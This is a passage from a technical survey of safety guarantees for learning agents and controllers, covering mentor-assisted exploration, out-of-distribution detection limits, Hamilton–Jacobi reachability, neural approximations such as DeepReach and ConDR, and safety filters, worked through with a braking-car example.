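Both standards are lenient, since they compare the agent with the best it could do from where it is now. An agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal, because nothing it does there could improve matters. Yet Cohen and colleagues prove that even this standard is dangerous if the true environment offers no way to approach maximal reward forever. In that case, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause it or lose access to it. Losing access means that, from some time on, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring about the event with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, it ends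 up destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated. They prove a slightly weaker version for weak optimality.

The proof again uses pairs of worlds. Suppose the agent has tried a dangerous manoeuvre n times and then stops. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximal reward forever after attempt n + 1. The agent must approach optimality in that environment too, so it has to keep trying. If each attempt destroys it with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 0.001, this bound falls to 1% after about 4,600 attempts.

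Cohen and colleagues give up optimality and aim to match a mentor instead. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to the mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. They prove that its probability of deferring goes to zero and that its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. They tested it in a simulated 10 × 10 grid where each cell held a permanent trap with probability 0.2, with a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. They caution that only its exploration is safe, because it could still generalise badly and destroy itself while acting on what it has learned.

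*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) extends the protection to those other steps. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible that a new situation will bring a reward of −L. When its predicted value drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. If an event takes K bits to describe as a computer program, and L is at least 2^(K+C) for some constant C, the agent is never the first to trigger it. Each extra bit in the description of a catastrophe doubles the L required. The guarantee assumes that the mentors never cause the catastrophe. The agent also avoids harmless novelty, and no computer can run it exactly.

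### Asking a mentor less and less often

If a mentor has to answer an agent's questions constantly, the mentor is effectively controlling the agent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines when an agent can ask for help less and less often and remain almost as safe as its mentor.

At each of T steps, the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on all T steps. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help should go to zero as T grows.

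The agent needs some way to apply advice to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, a form of smoothness:

|μ(x, mentor's action at x) − μ(x, mentor's action at x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

In words, advice given for a similar input x′ is almost as safe as advice for x itself.

In the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps has regret that approaches 1, even when the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe. The theorem holds even if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

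An example shows why. The interval is divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin toss in each decides which of two actions is safe. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where, with L = 1, it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being fatal. The agent runs for a million steps and asks for advice 1,000 times. It gets no advice in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each mistake is unlikely to be fatal, but there are about 450,000 of them, and the agent's chance of surviving is less than 1 in 10,000.

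Plaut and colleagues restore the guarantee by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. The class must have finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which it contains every combination of answers. Policies of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres" have VC dimension 1, because no such policy brakes at the longer of two distances but not at the shorter. The guarantee also requires that no small group of inputs is too likely. Under a stricter condition on the class, finite Littlestone dimension, the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs.

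The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and queries the mentor at random times to update the weights. It also queries the mentor whenever it is about to take an action and the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended that action. Queries become rarer because each answer covers nearby inputs, and a bounded space can hold only a limited number of separate neighbourhoods.

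With many inputs, though, the neighbourhoods take a long time to fill the space. If x consists of n numbers, the bound on the share of steps with a request shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. After a million steps, this factor is 10% for n = 1 and 72% for n = 10.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues improve the second figure to about 53% and extend the result to agents that must also earn high reward in a world that never resets. They stress that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure without error how similar two states are.

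Because a human may not be available to answer, Liaw and Plaut give the agent a safe way to abstain. Abstaining earns 0, and acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and acting is worthwhile on the most familiar input. If every input over T steps lies at distance T from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret per step, meaning its shortfall from the best possible reward, goes to zero. Acting on these inputs might always earn 1, or it might lose about LT each time, and abstaining doesn't reveal which is true. The agent can stay safe by never acting, but it may then miss a reward of 1 at every step.

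A guarantee is possible again if the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, because their typical distance then doesn't grow with T. Even then, a single careless first action can have infinite expected loss if the distribution's tail is so heavy that the expected distance is infinite. A car at 20 m/s also can't simply abstain, because it needs room to stop.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

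An agent that asks for help or abstains must recognise when an input is unlike those it knows. Detectors for such out-of-distribution inputs usually learn from familiar data alone, and that data is again consistent with two different worlds.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved in 2021 that no detector of unfamiliar inputs can be guaranteed to beat chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar distributions matter. For example, suppose a detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. If later inputs all come from that 95%, but in different proportions, the distribution has shifted and the detector accepts every one. Estimating how probable an input is doesn't solve the problem. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) describes how several kinds of image model failed to separate unfamiliar images from training images by estimated likelihood.

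*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that, for one family of problems, detection is learnable exactly when the learner can choose from every possible classifier, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. This requirement is demanding even with thirty yes-or-no features, whose billion or so combinations can be sorted into familiar and unfamiliar in about 2 to the power of a billion ways.

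Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory "highly pessimistic", given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data is enough for every problem in a class, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may depend on the problem. Several negative results become positive under the second definition, but an engineer then doesn't know in advance how much data is enough.

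The smoothness assumption that helps here is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If familiar inputs fill a bounded region and every unfamiliar input lies at least a known distance r from it, a detector can reject any input at least r from all its familiar samples. It then catches every unfamiliar input and, with enough samples, rarely rejects a familiar one. Practical detectors can seldom rely on such a gap.

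### When the model is known exactly

Complete knowledge of the model would remove all these problems, but a limit on computation would remain. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete switches, as in a car whose speed changes smoothly while its anti-lock brakes switch on and off. The reachability question is whether such a system can reach the failure set from a given starting state. No algorithm answers it correctly for all hybrid systems.

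*Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* (2020) describes the classical proof that no algorithm can decide reachability for all hybrid systems. The proof uses a hybrid system that simulates an arbitrary computer program and reaches a certain state exactly when the program halts. An algorithm for reachability could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible. Engineers can still prove particular systems safe, as the braking proof shows, but they have no method that works for every system.

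These constructions may need unrealistic precision. *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023) proves that reachability is decidable if the answer stays the same under sufficiently small perturbations. For systems that move in steps, *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines these perturbations by allowing each new state to be anywhere within ε of the state the model gives. An algorithm can search for a path to failure and, at the same time, for an ε small enough that failure remains unreachable. For a robust system, one of the two searches must succeed. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) extends the approach to general hybrid systems by showing that every true reachability property has a proof if it is robust in the paper's sense.

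The 28.6 m braking rule leaves no room for error, whereas a car that starts braking at 30 m stays safe even if its deceleration drops to about 6.7 m/s². However, *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems* also cites a proof that reachability remains undecidable under a different definition of robustness, in which a system that accepts one run must also accept all sufficiently similar runs.

### Whether the worst cases matter

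These theorems concern worst cases, while real surroundings often have structure. A proof can use that structure only by assuming it, and each assumption can be false on a particular road.

| Assumption | In the braking example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded disturbance | Every road permits at least 4 m/s² | The road is icy |
| Smoothness | Roads that look alike need similar braking | Clear ice looks like wet asphalt |
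| Known safe starting policy | An older controller can always take over in time | Engineers tested it only on dry roads |
| Mentor | A person knows the safe action and answers in time | At 35 m, the car must brake within 0.3 seconds |
| Simple mentor policy | One braking distance suits every road | The right distance depends on the grip |
| Fixed distribution | Next winter's roads resemble last winter's | The fleet moves to a snowier city |
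| Robustness margin | The car brakes at 30 m, not 28.6 m | Grip falls below 6.7 m/s² |

We can test the reply by asking whether an engineer could reasonably dismiss any of the worlds each proof uses. The theorem by Cohen and colleagues uses a world in which one more jump off a cliff brings maximal reward forever. Hardly anyone takes that world seriously, and an agent that gives it little weight can stop jumping. Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward across all computable environments, may stop exploring for this reason. The 10,000 coin tosses are also implausible for braking, since the safe action doesn't alternate thousands of times as the distance shrinks.

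The snow-covered road is different because ice and hidden ditches are both common in winter, so both are credible possibilities in the real world. The flooded road that a Waymo car entered in April 2026 is similar in that shallow and deep water can look the same from above. But the car had already slowed down, and stopping before the water would probably have been safe at either depth.

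## Computing safe states with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Given a model of the agent and a set of possible disturbances, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes which states are safe. It handles nonlinear dynamics, limited actions and bounded disturbances. It treats safety as a game between the controller, which tries to keep the agent out of the failure set, and an imaginary opponent, which chooses the disturbance and tries to force the agent in. If the controller can win from a given state against the best possible opponent, it can also keep the agent safe from that state under any real disturbance in the set.

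### A game against the road

The method needs a function g(x) that measures the margin to failure in state x. It is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside. For the braking car, g can be the distance d to the obstacle. The score of a run is the smallest value of g during the run, so a car that stops 2 m short of the obstacle scores 2. The controller picks actions to raise the score, and the disturbance acts to lower it.

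The value V(x) is the score from state x when both sides play as well as they can. If V(x) ≥ 0, the controller can avoid failure whatever the disturbance does, so the safe set consists of the states with V(x) ≥ 0. The remaining states, from which the disturbance can force a failure, form the backward reachable tube. (Some authors count g = 0 as a failure and put the states with V = 0 in the tube too.)

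The value depends on what each side knows when it moves. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) set out the usual rule in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. The disturbance is non-anticipative, meaning that its choice can depend on the controller's past and current actions but not its future ones. Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026) point out in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* that this gives the disturbance an instantaneous advantage, because it can respond to the action the controller is taking. The controller knows the current state exactly but has to act before it knows how the disturbance will respond.

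On the snow-covered bend, where either the road was icy or the verge hid a ditch, whether the car can escape depends on whether it or the disturbance moves first. If the car moves first, the disturbance can be ice when the car brakes and a ditch when it steers away. If the disturbance were fixed first and the car could see it, the car would always escape. The order makes no difference for a car braking in a straight line, because braking hard is best on every surface.

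Engineers let the disturbance react to the controller, even though a real road does not respond to the driver. They do this because a controller that keeps the system safe under those conditions will also keep it safe when the disturbance does not react, and because some disturbances, such as other drivers, do react.

### Working backwards from the last moment

The value is easiest to compute from the end. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, give the recursion for an agent that acts in discrete steps. With n steps left to go, it reads

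V(x, 0) = g(x)

V(x, n+1) = min{ g(x), max over u, min over w, of V(next state, n) }

In words, the value is either the margin now or the best value the controller can secure for the next state, whichever is smaller.

Suppose the car is 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, on a road that permits at least 4 m/s² of braking, and each step lasts one second. With no time left, the value is 50 m. With one second left it is 32 m, because the car covers 18 m in its first second of braking. With two, three and four seconds left it is 18, 8 and 2 m. With five or more seconds left it is 0, because the car takes five seconds to stop and does so at the obstacle.

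Making the steps ever shorter turns the recursion into the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality. Isaacs is Rufus Isaacs, a founder of the theory of such games. In the form that Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, use, it is

max{ ∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V), V − g(x) } = 0, with V(0, x) = g(x)

H(x, p) = max over u in U, min over w in W, of p · f(x, u, w)

Here τ is the time left, and V(τ, x) is the value in state x with time τ left. ∂V/∂τ is the rate at which V changes as τ grows. ∇V lists the slope of V along each component of the state, and p stands for that list in the definition of H. The function f now gives the rate at which the state changes, instead of the next state. U is the set of available actions, and W is the disturbance set. The product p · f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. The Hamiltonian H is that rate when the controller picks its best action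 and the disturbance is the worst one in W for that action.

The equation requires both terms in the braces to be zero or negative everywhere, and at least one of them to be zero. When V − g is zero, the present is the worst moment of the run. When the other term is zero, the worst moment may lie ahead, and the value stays constant along the trajectory under optimal play.

### Solving the braking car

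For the car, d changes at the rate −v and v changes at the rate −b, where b is the deceleration it gets. That is either the braking it asks for or the most the road permits, whichever is smaller. Assume that the road always permits at least a, and that the brakes can deliver that much. The controller's best action is to brake fully and the disturbance's worst reply is a grip of exactly a. The car then stops after v/a seconds and v²/(2a) metres, so for any horizon at least that long

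V = d − v²/(2a)

V satisfies the equation. Its slope is 1 in d and −v/a in v, so H = −v + (v/a) × a = 0. V also no longer changes with τ, so the first term is zero. The second term, V − g, is −v²/(2a), which is never positive, so the larger of the two is zero, as the equation requires. With a = 7, V is the margin m = d − v²/14 from the braking proof.

With a shorter horizon, the solution is V = d − vτ + ½aτ², which can make an unsafe state look safe. On ice with a = 1, a car 90 m from an obstacle and moving at 20 m/s has a value of 2.5 m over a five-second horizon. The guarantee holds for those five seconds, but the car ends them 2.5 m from the obstacle and still moving at 15 m/s. An engineer who wants safety without a time limit has to extend the horizon until V stops changing, which happens at 2.9 seconds on a road with a = 7 and at 20 seconds on ice.

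Most problems have no formula like this one, and their value functions are often not smooth. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, V is the value of the better option, and it has a crease where the two are equally good, so its slopes do not exist there. Mathematicians therefore use a weaker notion of solution, the viscosity solution, and Hirsch and colleagues prove that the value function is the only continuous viscosity solution.

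Besides avoiding failure, their theorem covers reach-avoid tasks, in which the agent, such as a car pulling into a lay-by, must reach a target by a deadline without failing on the way. Hirsch and colleagues add the option of ending in a chosen set of states at the deadline, which lets them chain problems together. If a car will pass from dry tarmac to wet at a known time, the value function for the wet stretch can serve as the end condition for the dry one.

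### The price of a weak bound

The safe set shrinks as the guaranteed deceleration falls. The last column below gives the share of states that remain certified, out of all combinations of speed up to 30 m/s and distance up to 100 m.

| Guaranteed deceleration a | V at 50 m and 20 m/s | Highest certified speed at 50 m | Share of states certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | 21.4 m | 26.5 m/s | 79% |
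| 4 m/s² | 0 | 20 m/s | 63% |
| 1 m/s² | −150 m | 10 m/s | 31% |
| 0.1 m/s² | −1,950 m | 3.2 m/s | 10% |

On this range of speeds and distances, the share is proportional to the square root of a when a is small, so it goes to zero as a does. If grip has no positive lower bound, then for every moving car and every distance, some grip is low enough to cause a collision. V is then minus infinity unless v = 0, so the method certifies only stationary cars. If the obstacle may also approach at any speed, the method certifies no cars at all.

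Hirsch and colleagues assume that the sets of actions and disturbances are compact, meaning closed and bounded, but that assumption is not enough to get a useful answer. In this example, grips from 0 to 8 m/s² form a compact set, and the calculation runs but finds no safe moving state. The bound also has to exclude conditions in which no action would help.

If the bound is too optimistic, the safety guarantee fails, as the braking proof did on ice. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 50 m from an obstacle, is at the edge of the safe set computed for a = 4 m/s². If the road permits only 1 m/s² of braking, the car hits the obstacle at 17.3 m/s.

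### What a grid costs

When V has no formula, the classical approach is to compute it on a grid. The program divides the range of each state variable into points and sets V = g at every combination of them. At each grid point, it then estimates the slopes of V from the neighbouring points and finds the best action and the worst reply. It moves V back by one small time step and lowers it to g wherever it has risen above g. The program repeats these steps, from estimating the slopes onward, until it reaches the horizon or V stops changing.

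With 100 points per dimension, the braking car needs 10,000 cells, which a laptop can handle. Three dimensions need 10⁶ cells and six need 10¹². A model of a car in traffic reaches six dimensions with just two coordinates, heading, speed, steering angle and the speed of one other vehicle. At eight bytes a cell, 10¹² cells occupy 8 terabytes, and a machine updating 100 million cells a second would take nearly three hours per time step. A 13-dimensional drone model would need 10²⁶ cells.

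Using ten points per dimension would reduce a six-dimensional grid to a million cells, but neighbouring speeds would then be about 3 m/s apart. On a road where the car can brake at 4 m/s², the stopping distances from 20 and 23 m/s differ by 16 m.

Givens and colleagues note that exact methods can reach higher dimensions if the dynamics split into self-contained parts, which they often don't. Engineers usually use a simpler model instead. For example, Borquez and colleagues describe a robot with twelve motorised joints using four numbers. Their grid has 70 × 70 × 40 × 5 points, just under a million in total, with only five for the speed. Computing the value function took about seven hours on a laptop processor.

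A seven-hour computation is acceptable if the obstacles never move. A robot that discovers obstacles as it goes needs a new value function each time it observes a new environment, and Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, considers this too much computation to repeat online. Small problems take much less time. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, timed a modern solver on a robot with three state variables. The solver took about a second with 64 grid points along each axis of the plane and 26 seconds with 256.

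The grid solution is also an approximation. Its error depends on the grid spacing, so engineers can use a finer grid to reduce the error or add a margin to allow for it.

### A neural network in place of the grid

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, stores V in a neural network that takes a state and the time left as inputs and outputs a value. Training picks random states and times, computes the slopes of the network's output, inserts them into the variational inequality, and adjusts the network to bring the left-hand side closer to zero. Any remaining difference from zero is called the residual. DeepReach doesn't use a grid, so memory no longer grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

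The guarantee does not carry over because, as Givens and colleagues point out, the network equals the true value function only if the residual is zero everywhere, which never happens in practice. The sign of the residual then matters a great deal.

The braking car shows why. Suppose that the road permits at least 7 m/s², but the network has learned V = d − v²/16, which would be correct for 8 m/s². The first term of the equation is then v/8, or 2.5 at 20 m/s. The residual is positive and the learned value is too high, so the network certifies the car as safe at 25 m when it needs 28.6 m to stop. If the network has learned V = d − v²/12 instead, the residual is −3.3 and the car must start braking at 33.3 m, which is safe but wastes some room. DeepReach's training penalises the two errors according to size alone, so it does not favour the safe one.

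Givens and colleagues change the training to favour the harmless error. In their method, ConDR, the network's output has the form

V(τ, x) = g(x) − τ × (a positive number computed by the network)

so V can never exceed g, however badly training goes. They also train the first term of the equation to be −ε or less instead of zero, where ε is a chosen safety margin. Another part of the training objective prevents the network from meeting this target by declaring every state unsafe.

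They prove that the exact solution V_ε of the shifted equation satisfies

V_true − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V_true

so it never calls an unsafe state safe and gives up at most ετ of the true margin. For the car, with ε = 0.5 m/s and the 2.9 seconds that it needs to stop, that is at most 1.4 m of extra distance. The margin also absorbs errors in the model as long as they change the Hamiltonian by no more than ε. At 20 m/s, this covers a road whose grip is about 0.17 m/s² lower than assumed, so the protection is real but small.

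The proof applies to the exact solution of the shifted equation, which a trained network only approximates. If the network's first term exceeds zero by at most δ anywhere, raising the safety threshold from 0 to δT, where T is the horizon, restores the guarantee. But finding δ requires checking infinitely many states, and Givens and colleagues acknowledge that a finite sample can give only a probabilistic estimate.

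Experiments compared ConDR with DeepReach and with a DeepReach variant that also learns from simulated runs. The test systems were two aircraft in three and six dimensions, several vehicles in nine, and a quadrotor drone in 13, all over a horizon of one time unit. In every setting, ConDR misclassified the fewest unsafe states as safe and had the fewest collisions. This is good evidence that biasing the errors works, although some errors remain.

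Derajić uses a similar construction, in which the value is a directly computed distance minus a learned correction that cannot be negative. The predicted safe set therefore never overlaps an obstacle that the robot has represented, however large the approximation error. This guarantee is useful, but it only excludes states in which the car has already hit the obstacle. Excluding a car that is 10 m away and approaching at 20 m/s depends on the learned correction.

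Software can also bound a network's residual over a whole region instead of sampling it. *Certified approximate reachability* and related work, as Muenprasitivej and Aksaray describe them, use automated reasoning tools to prove such a bound, which yields a set guaranteed either to contain the true set or to lie inside it. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) obtains certified error bounds for the equation without an opponent, using a network with a single hidden layer of 400 units. Larger networks generally gave tighter bounds but took longer to verify. The method remains challenging in higher dimensions, according to the paper, and those are the problems for which engineers most need the network.

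### Learning the value by trial and error

Reinforcement learning offers another way to avoid the grid. The learner tries actions, observes the next state and updates its estimate of V, so it can work with a simulator whose equations nobody has written down. But if the horizon is unlimited, the plain recursion has many solutions, including any constant below the lowest value of g. A learner that starts from a poor guess may therefore never correct it.

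In 2019 Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues solved this with a discounted safety Bellman equation. With a disturbance added, it is

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u, min over w, of V(next state) }

where γ is a number slightly below 1. It is as if the run might end after each step with probability 1 − γ and be scored on its margin at that moment. Each update now shrinks the error by at least the factor γ, so there is only one solution and repeated updates converge to it.

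The discount also makes distant dangers look smaller. When the car is 48 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, on a road with a = 4, it needs 50 m to stop, so the true value is −2 m. With one-second steps again and γ = 0.9, the exact solution of the discounted equation is about +8 m, which would certify the car as safe even though it is certain to crash. With γ = 0.99, the solution is about −0.9 m, which has the right sign. A γ close to 1 gives a more accurate answer but slows learning. If γ stays fixed, no amount of training removes this bias, because the learner converges to the solution of the discounted problem rather than the original one.

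Feng and colleagues identify another weakness that arises when the learner also has to train an opponent. The estimate of V, the controller and the disturbance all change at once, each trained using the other two, and errors build up over a long horizon.

Their own method returns to the undiscounted recursion and works backwards from the final time in short windows. It trains a network on one window, freezes it, and uses it as the end condition for the preceding window. When actions enter the dynamics linearly, the best action in continuous time lies at an extreme, such as full braking or none. The program therefore tries each control at its two extremes, uses the network to compare the resulting states, and trains the controller to choose the extreme that leads to the better one. It does the same for the disturbance, but selects the extreme that leads to the worse state.

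The hardest test was a 13-dimensional quadrotor that had to pass through a gap in a wall without exceeding limits on its speed and rotation. The network misclassified as safe 0.14% of the starting states from which the drone failed, compared with 1.95% for a DeepReach variant and 68% for a reinforcement-learning baseline. It classified 3.73% of the state space as safe, and a statistical test confirmed nearly all of this, 3.65%, with at most 1% violations. Both percentages are small mainly because gravity makes the drone fail from most randomly chosen starting states. The test confirmed no part of either competitor's safe set.

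Feng and colleagues also trained networks for systems with 40 and 80 state variables. These systems split into simple parts, so the true answer is known. The networks accepted 2.3% of the states they should have rejected with 40 variables, and 2.1% with 80. The DeepReach variant was almost as good, at 2.6% and 2.1%, so dimension alone does not make a problem hard for a network. Long horizons and value functions with sharp creases seem to be harder.

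The false-positive rate can be high even when the controller rarely fails. In a ten-dimensional problem with two cars in a narrow passage, the controller failed in only 286 of 100,000 runs, yet the reported false-positive rate was 100%. All the starting states were safe by construction and the network had classified them as safe, so every failure counted as a false positive.

The method has also been tested on a small radio-controlled car, which completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track at up to 1.5 m/s without a collision when the learned value function could override its driving. Without the override, it had three collisions in the first lap. Training against disturbances had provided a margin for about 50 milliseconds of delay and for differences between the simulated and real cars. But the car's position came from an external motion-capture system, because its own laser scanner lost accuracy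 at higher speeds. Feng and colleagues also note that restricting the policy to extreme actions stops the method from converging to the exact solution in discrete time.

### Certifying a learned safe set

Muenprasitivej and Aksaray assume the network will make errors, so they test its safe set before a robot uses it. Their network takes a map of obstacles and returns the whole value function for a wheeled robot whose state consists of two position coordinates and a heading. They trained it on 250 maps that a grid solver had solved exactly. The robot must return to a known safe region within eight seconds without hitting anything.

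On new maps with three obstacles, the network's values had a relative error of 3.5%, compared with 32% for a version of DeepReach that also adapts to different maps. The network wrongly accepted unsafe states amounting to 0.19% of the size of the true safe set. DeepReach wrongly accepted only 0.09%, because its errors were mostly cautious, and it missed 15% of the safe states. Before certification, the more accurate network was slightly more dangerous, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to safety.

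To certify a set, the program draws thousands of starting states from it and simulates the controller from each one without any disturbance. It then enlarges the obstacles and shrinks the safe region by the farthest distance that any permitted disturbance could have pushed the robot. Under the paper's disturbance limits, this margin grows to about 0.55 m after eight seconds. A run that succeeds with the margin would also succeed under every disturbance within those limits, so each starting state needs only one simulation. If too many runs fail, the program tries a smaller set with a stricter threshold.

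A form of scenario optimisation guarantees that at least 95% of the states in the certified set are safe, with a one-in-a-million chance that unlucky sampling made this claim wrong. The certified sets covered about 78% of the true safe set and, in tests on 20 maps, contained no unsafe states. In a separate check of a stricter set, which allowed a failure rate of 0.5%, two of 4,000 simulated runs failed. In both runs, the robot was late reaching the safe region but did not hit anything.

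The 95% refers to states drawn uniformly from the certified set, but a robot visits some states more often than others. If the unsafe 5% lie along a narrow gap that the robot uses every day, its failure rate could be much higher than 5%. The exact value function doesn't have this problem, because every state in its safe set is safe if the model is right.

| Method | State dimensions | Error | What remains of the guarantee |
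|---|---|---|---|
| Grid solver | 3 and 4 in these studies | Depends on the grid spacing | All of it, up to the grid error |
| DeepReach, adapted to several maps | 3 | 32% in the value; false safe states 0.09% of the true set | None without a further check |
| Discounted Bellman equation | Depends on the learner | Too optimistic even when solved exactly, unless γ approaches 1 | None without a further check |
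| ConDR | 3, 6, 9 and 13 | Fewest false safe states of three methods | A proof for the exact solution; an estimate from samples for the network |
| Feng and colleagues | 13 | 0.14% of failing states accepted | At most 1% violations in the confirmed part of the set |
| Muenprasitivej and Aksaray | 3 | 3.5% in the value; false safe states 0.19% of the true set | At least 95% of certified states are safe |

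The exact solution gives Level III safety under its assumptions, while the statistical certificates give Level II. All of them depend on the disturbance bound from the original game. A check that uses the same model and bound can detect an error by the network, but not an error in the bound.

### A four-legged robot on an obstacle course

Borquez and colleagues tested the method on a robot that switches between several gaits, which makes it a hybrid system. They compute a separate value function for each mode. At every time step, the program compares the value of staying in the current mode with the value after each available switch and keeps the best. If the state forces a switch, as when a jumping robot leaves the ground, the program drops the option of staying. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of modes but exponentially with the number of continuous variables.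 Because no algorithm can solve reachability for every hybrid system, the program only approximates the answer and may not finish for some systems.

The robot, a dog-sized Unitree Go1, had to weave between poles, climb a slope, crawl under a bar and cross slippery ground. A planner chose the gait, turning rate and forward force, and a separate controller moved the legs. The planner's model included only the body's position, heading and forward speed. Borquez and colleagues treated everything else, such as slipping feet or delays in the leg controller, as a disturbance of at most 0.5 m/s, a bound they based on empirical estimates.

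The real robot reached the goal without a collision in all ten trials, on loose ground and with people pushing and dragging it, both with a leg controller based on a physical model and with one trained by reinforcement learning. In one run, someone pulled the robot back towards the overhead bar, and the planner switched it to crawling again. Ten independent trials without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 26%. The planner also had information about the obstacles in advance and got the robot's position from a motion-capture system.

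The collisions happened in simulation. Borquez and colleagues pushed the robot's body with disturbances of increasing size and ran 100 trials for each planner at each level. They compared their planner with predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short distance ahead, and with predictive control with extra safety constraints. The figures are the share of runs reaching the goal that had no collision.

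| Disturbance added | Reachability planner | Predictive control | Predictive control with safety constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.2 m/s | 99% | 84% | 90% |
| 0.4 m/s | 81% | 48% | 44% |

Nearly a fifth of the reachability planner's successful runs included a collision when the added disturbance was 0.4 m/s, although this was below the bound of 0.5 m/s. Borquez and colleagues explain that the bound also had to cover the mismatch between the planner's model and the moving robot. If the disturbance and the mismatch act in the same direction, a mismatch above 0.1 m/s brings the total over the bound that the proof assumes.

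They describe the collisions as shallow. The robot overlapped the obstacles by 4.8 cm on average at the deepest point, which is within the margin of error of a grid with points 10 cm apart. Some of the contacts may therefore be due as much to the grid approximation as to the broken assumption. A larger disturbance bound would have covered more of the pushes, but it would also have made the planner stay farther from every pole, and with a large enough bound the robot would have had no certified way through the course.

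## Safety filters that override an unsafe action

A safety filter checks each action that a controller proposes and replaces any that would take the agent out of the safe set. The controller can be anything, including an unverified neural network, because the guarantee depends on the filter, the model and the disturbance set. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can compute the safe set, but several kinds of filter work without computing all of it.

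### The nearest safe action

Brunke and colleagues write the common scheme as a small optimisation problem, which the filter solves at every step:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_learned‖²

so that f(x, u, w) is in the safe set for every w in the disturbance set

Of the actions that keep the next state safe whatever the disturbance, the filter picks the one closest to the learned action. If the learned action is one of them, the agent takes it unchanged.

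Suppose the braking car has a filter that runs every tenth of a second, on roads that permit braking of at least 7 m/s². The learned controller coasts towards the obstacle at 20 m/s, a speed from which the car needs 28.6 m to stop. If the filter runs when the car is 31 m away, it does nothing, because coasting until the next step leaves the car at 29 m. If it runs at 30 m, coasting would leave the car at 28 m, so the filter applies the gentlest braking that keeps the car in the safe set, about 2 m/s². That puts the car on the boundary of the set, and from the next step onwards the filter must apply the full 7 m/s², so the car goes from coasting to an emergency stop in two steps.

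### Barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the intervention more gradual. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The engineer chooses the rate γ. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, h is zero and may not fall at all, so h can shrink towards zero but never cross it. For an agent that acts in discrete steps, Schoellig and colleagues give the condition as

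h(next state) − h(state) ≥ −α(h(state))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(h) ≤ h. Setting α(h) = h only requires the next h to be zero or above, which is the abrupt filter just described.

For the braking car, take h = d − v²/(2a) with a = 7 m/s². The distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed at the rate b, so

dh/dt = −v + vb/a

and the barrier condition becomes

b ≥ a(1 − γh/v)

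With γ = 1 per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s with 40 m left to stop has h = 40 − 28.6 = 11.4, so the filter requires braking of at least 7 × (1 − 11.4/20) = 3 m/s². A higher γ lets the car get closer before the filter acts.

| Distance at 20 m/s | Least braking, γ = 1 per second | Least braking, γ = 5 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 48.6 m | 0 | 0 |
| 40 m | 3.0 m/s² | 0 |
| 35 m | 4.8 m/s² | 0 |
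| 30 m | 6.5 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² |
| 28.6 m | 7.0 m/s² | 7.0 m/s² |

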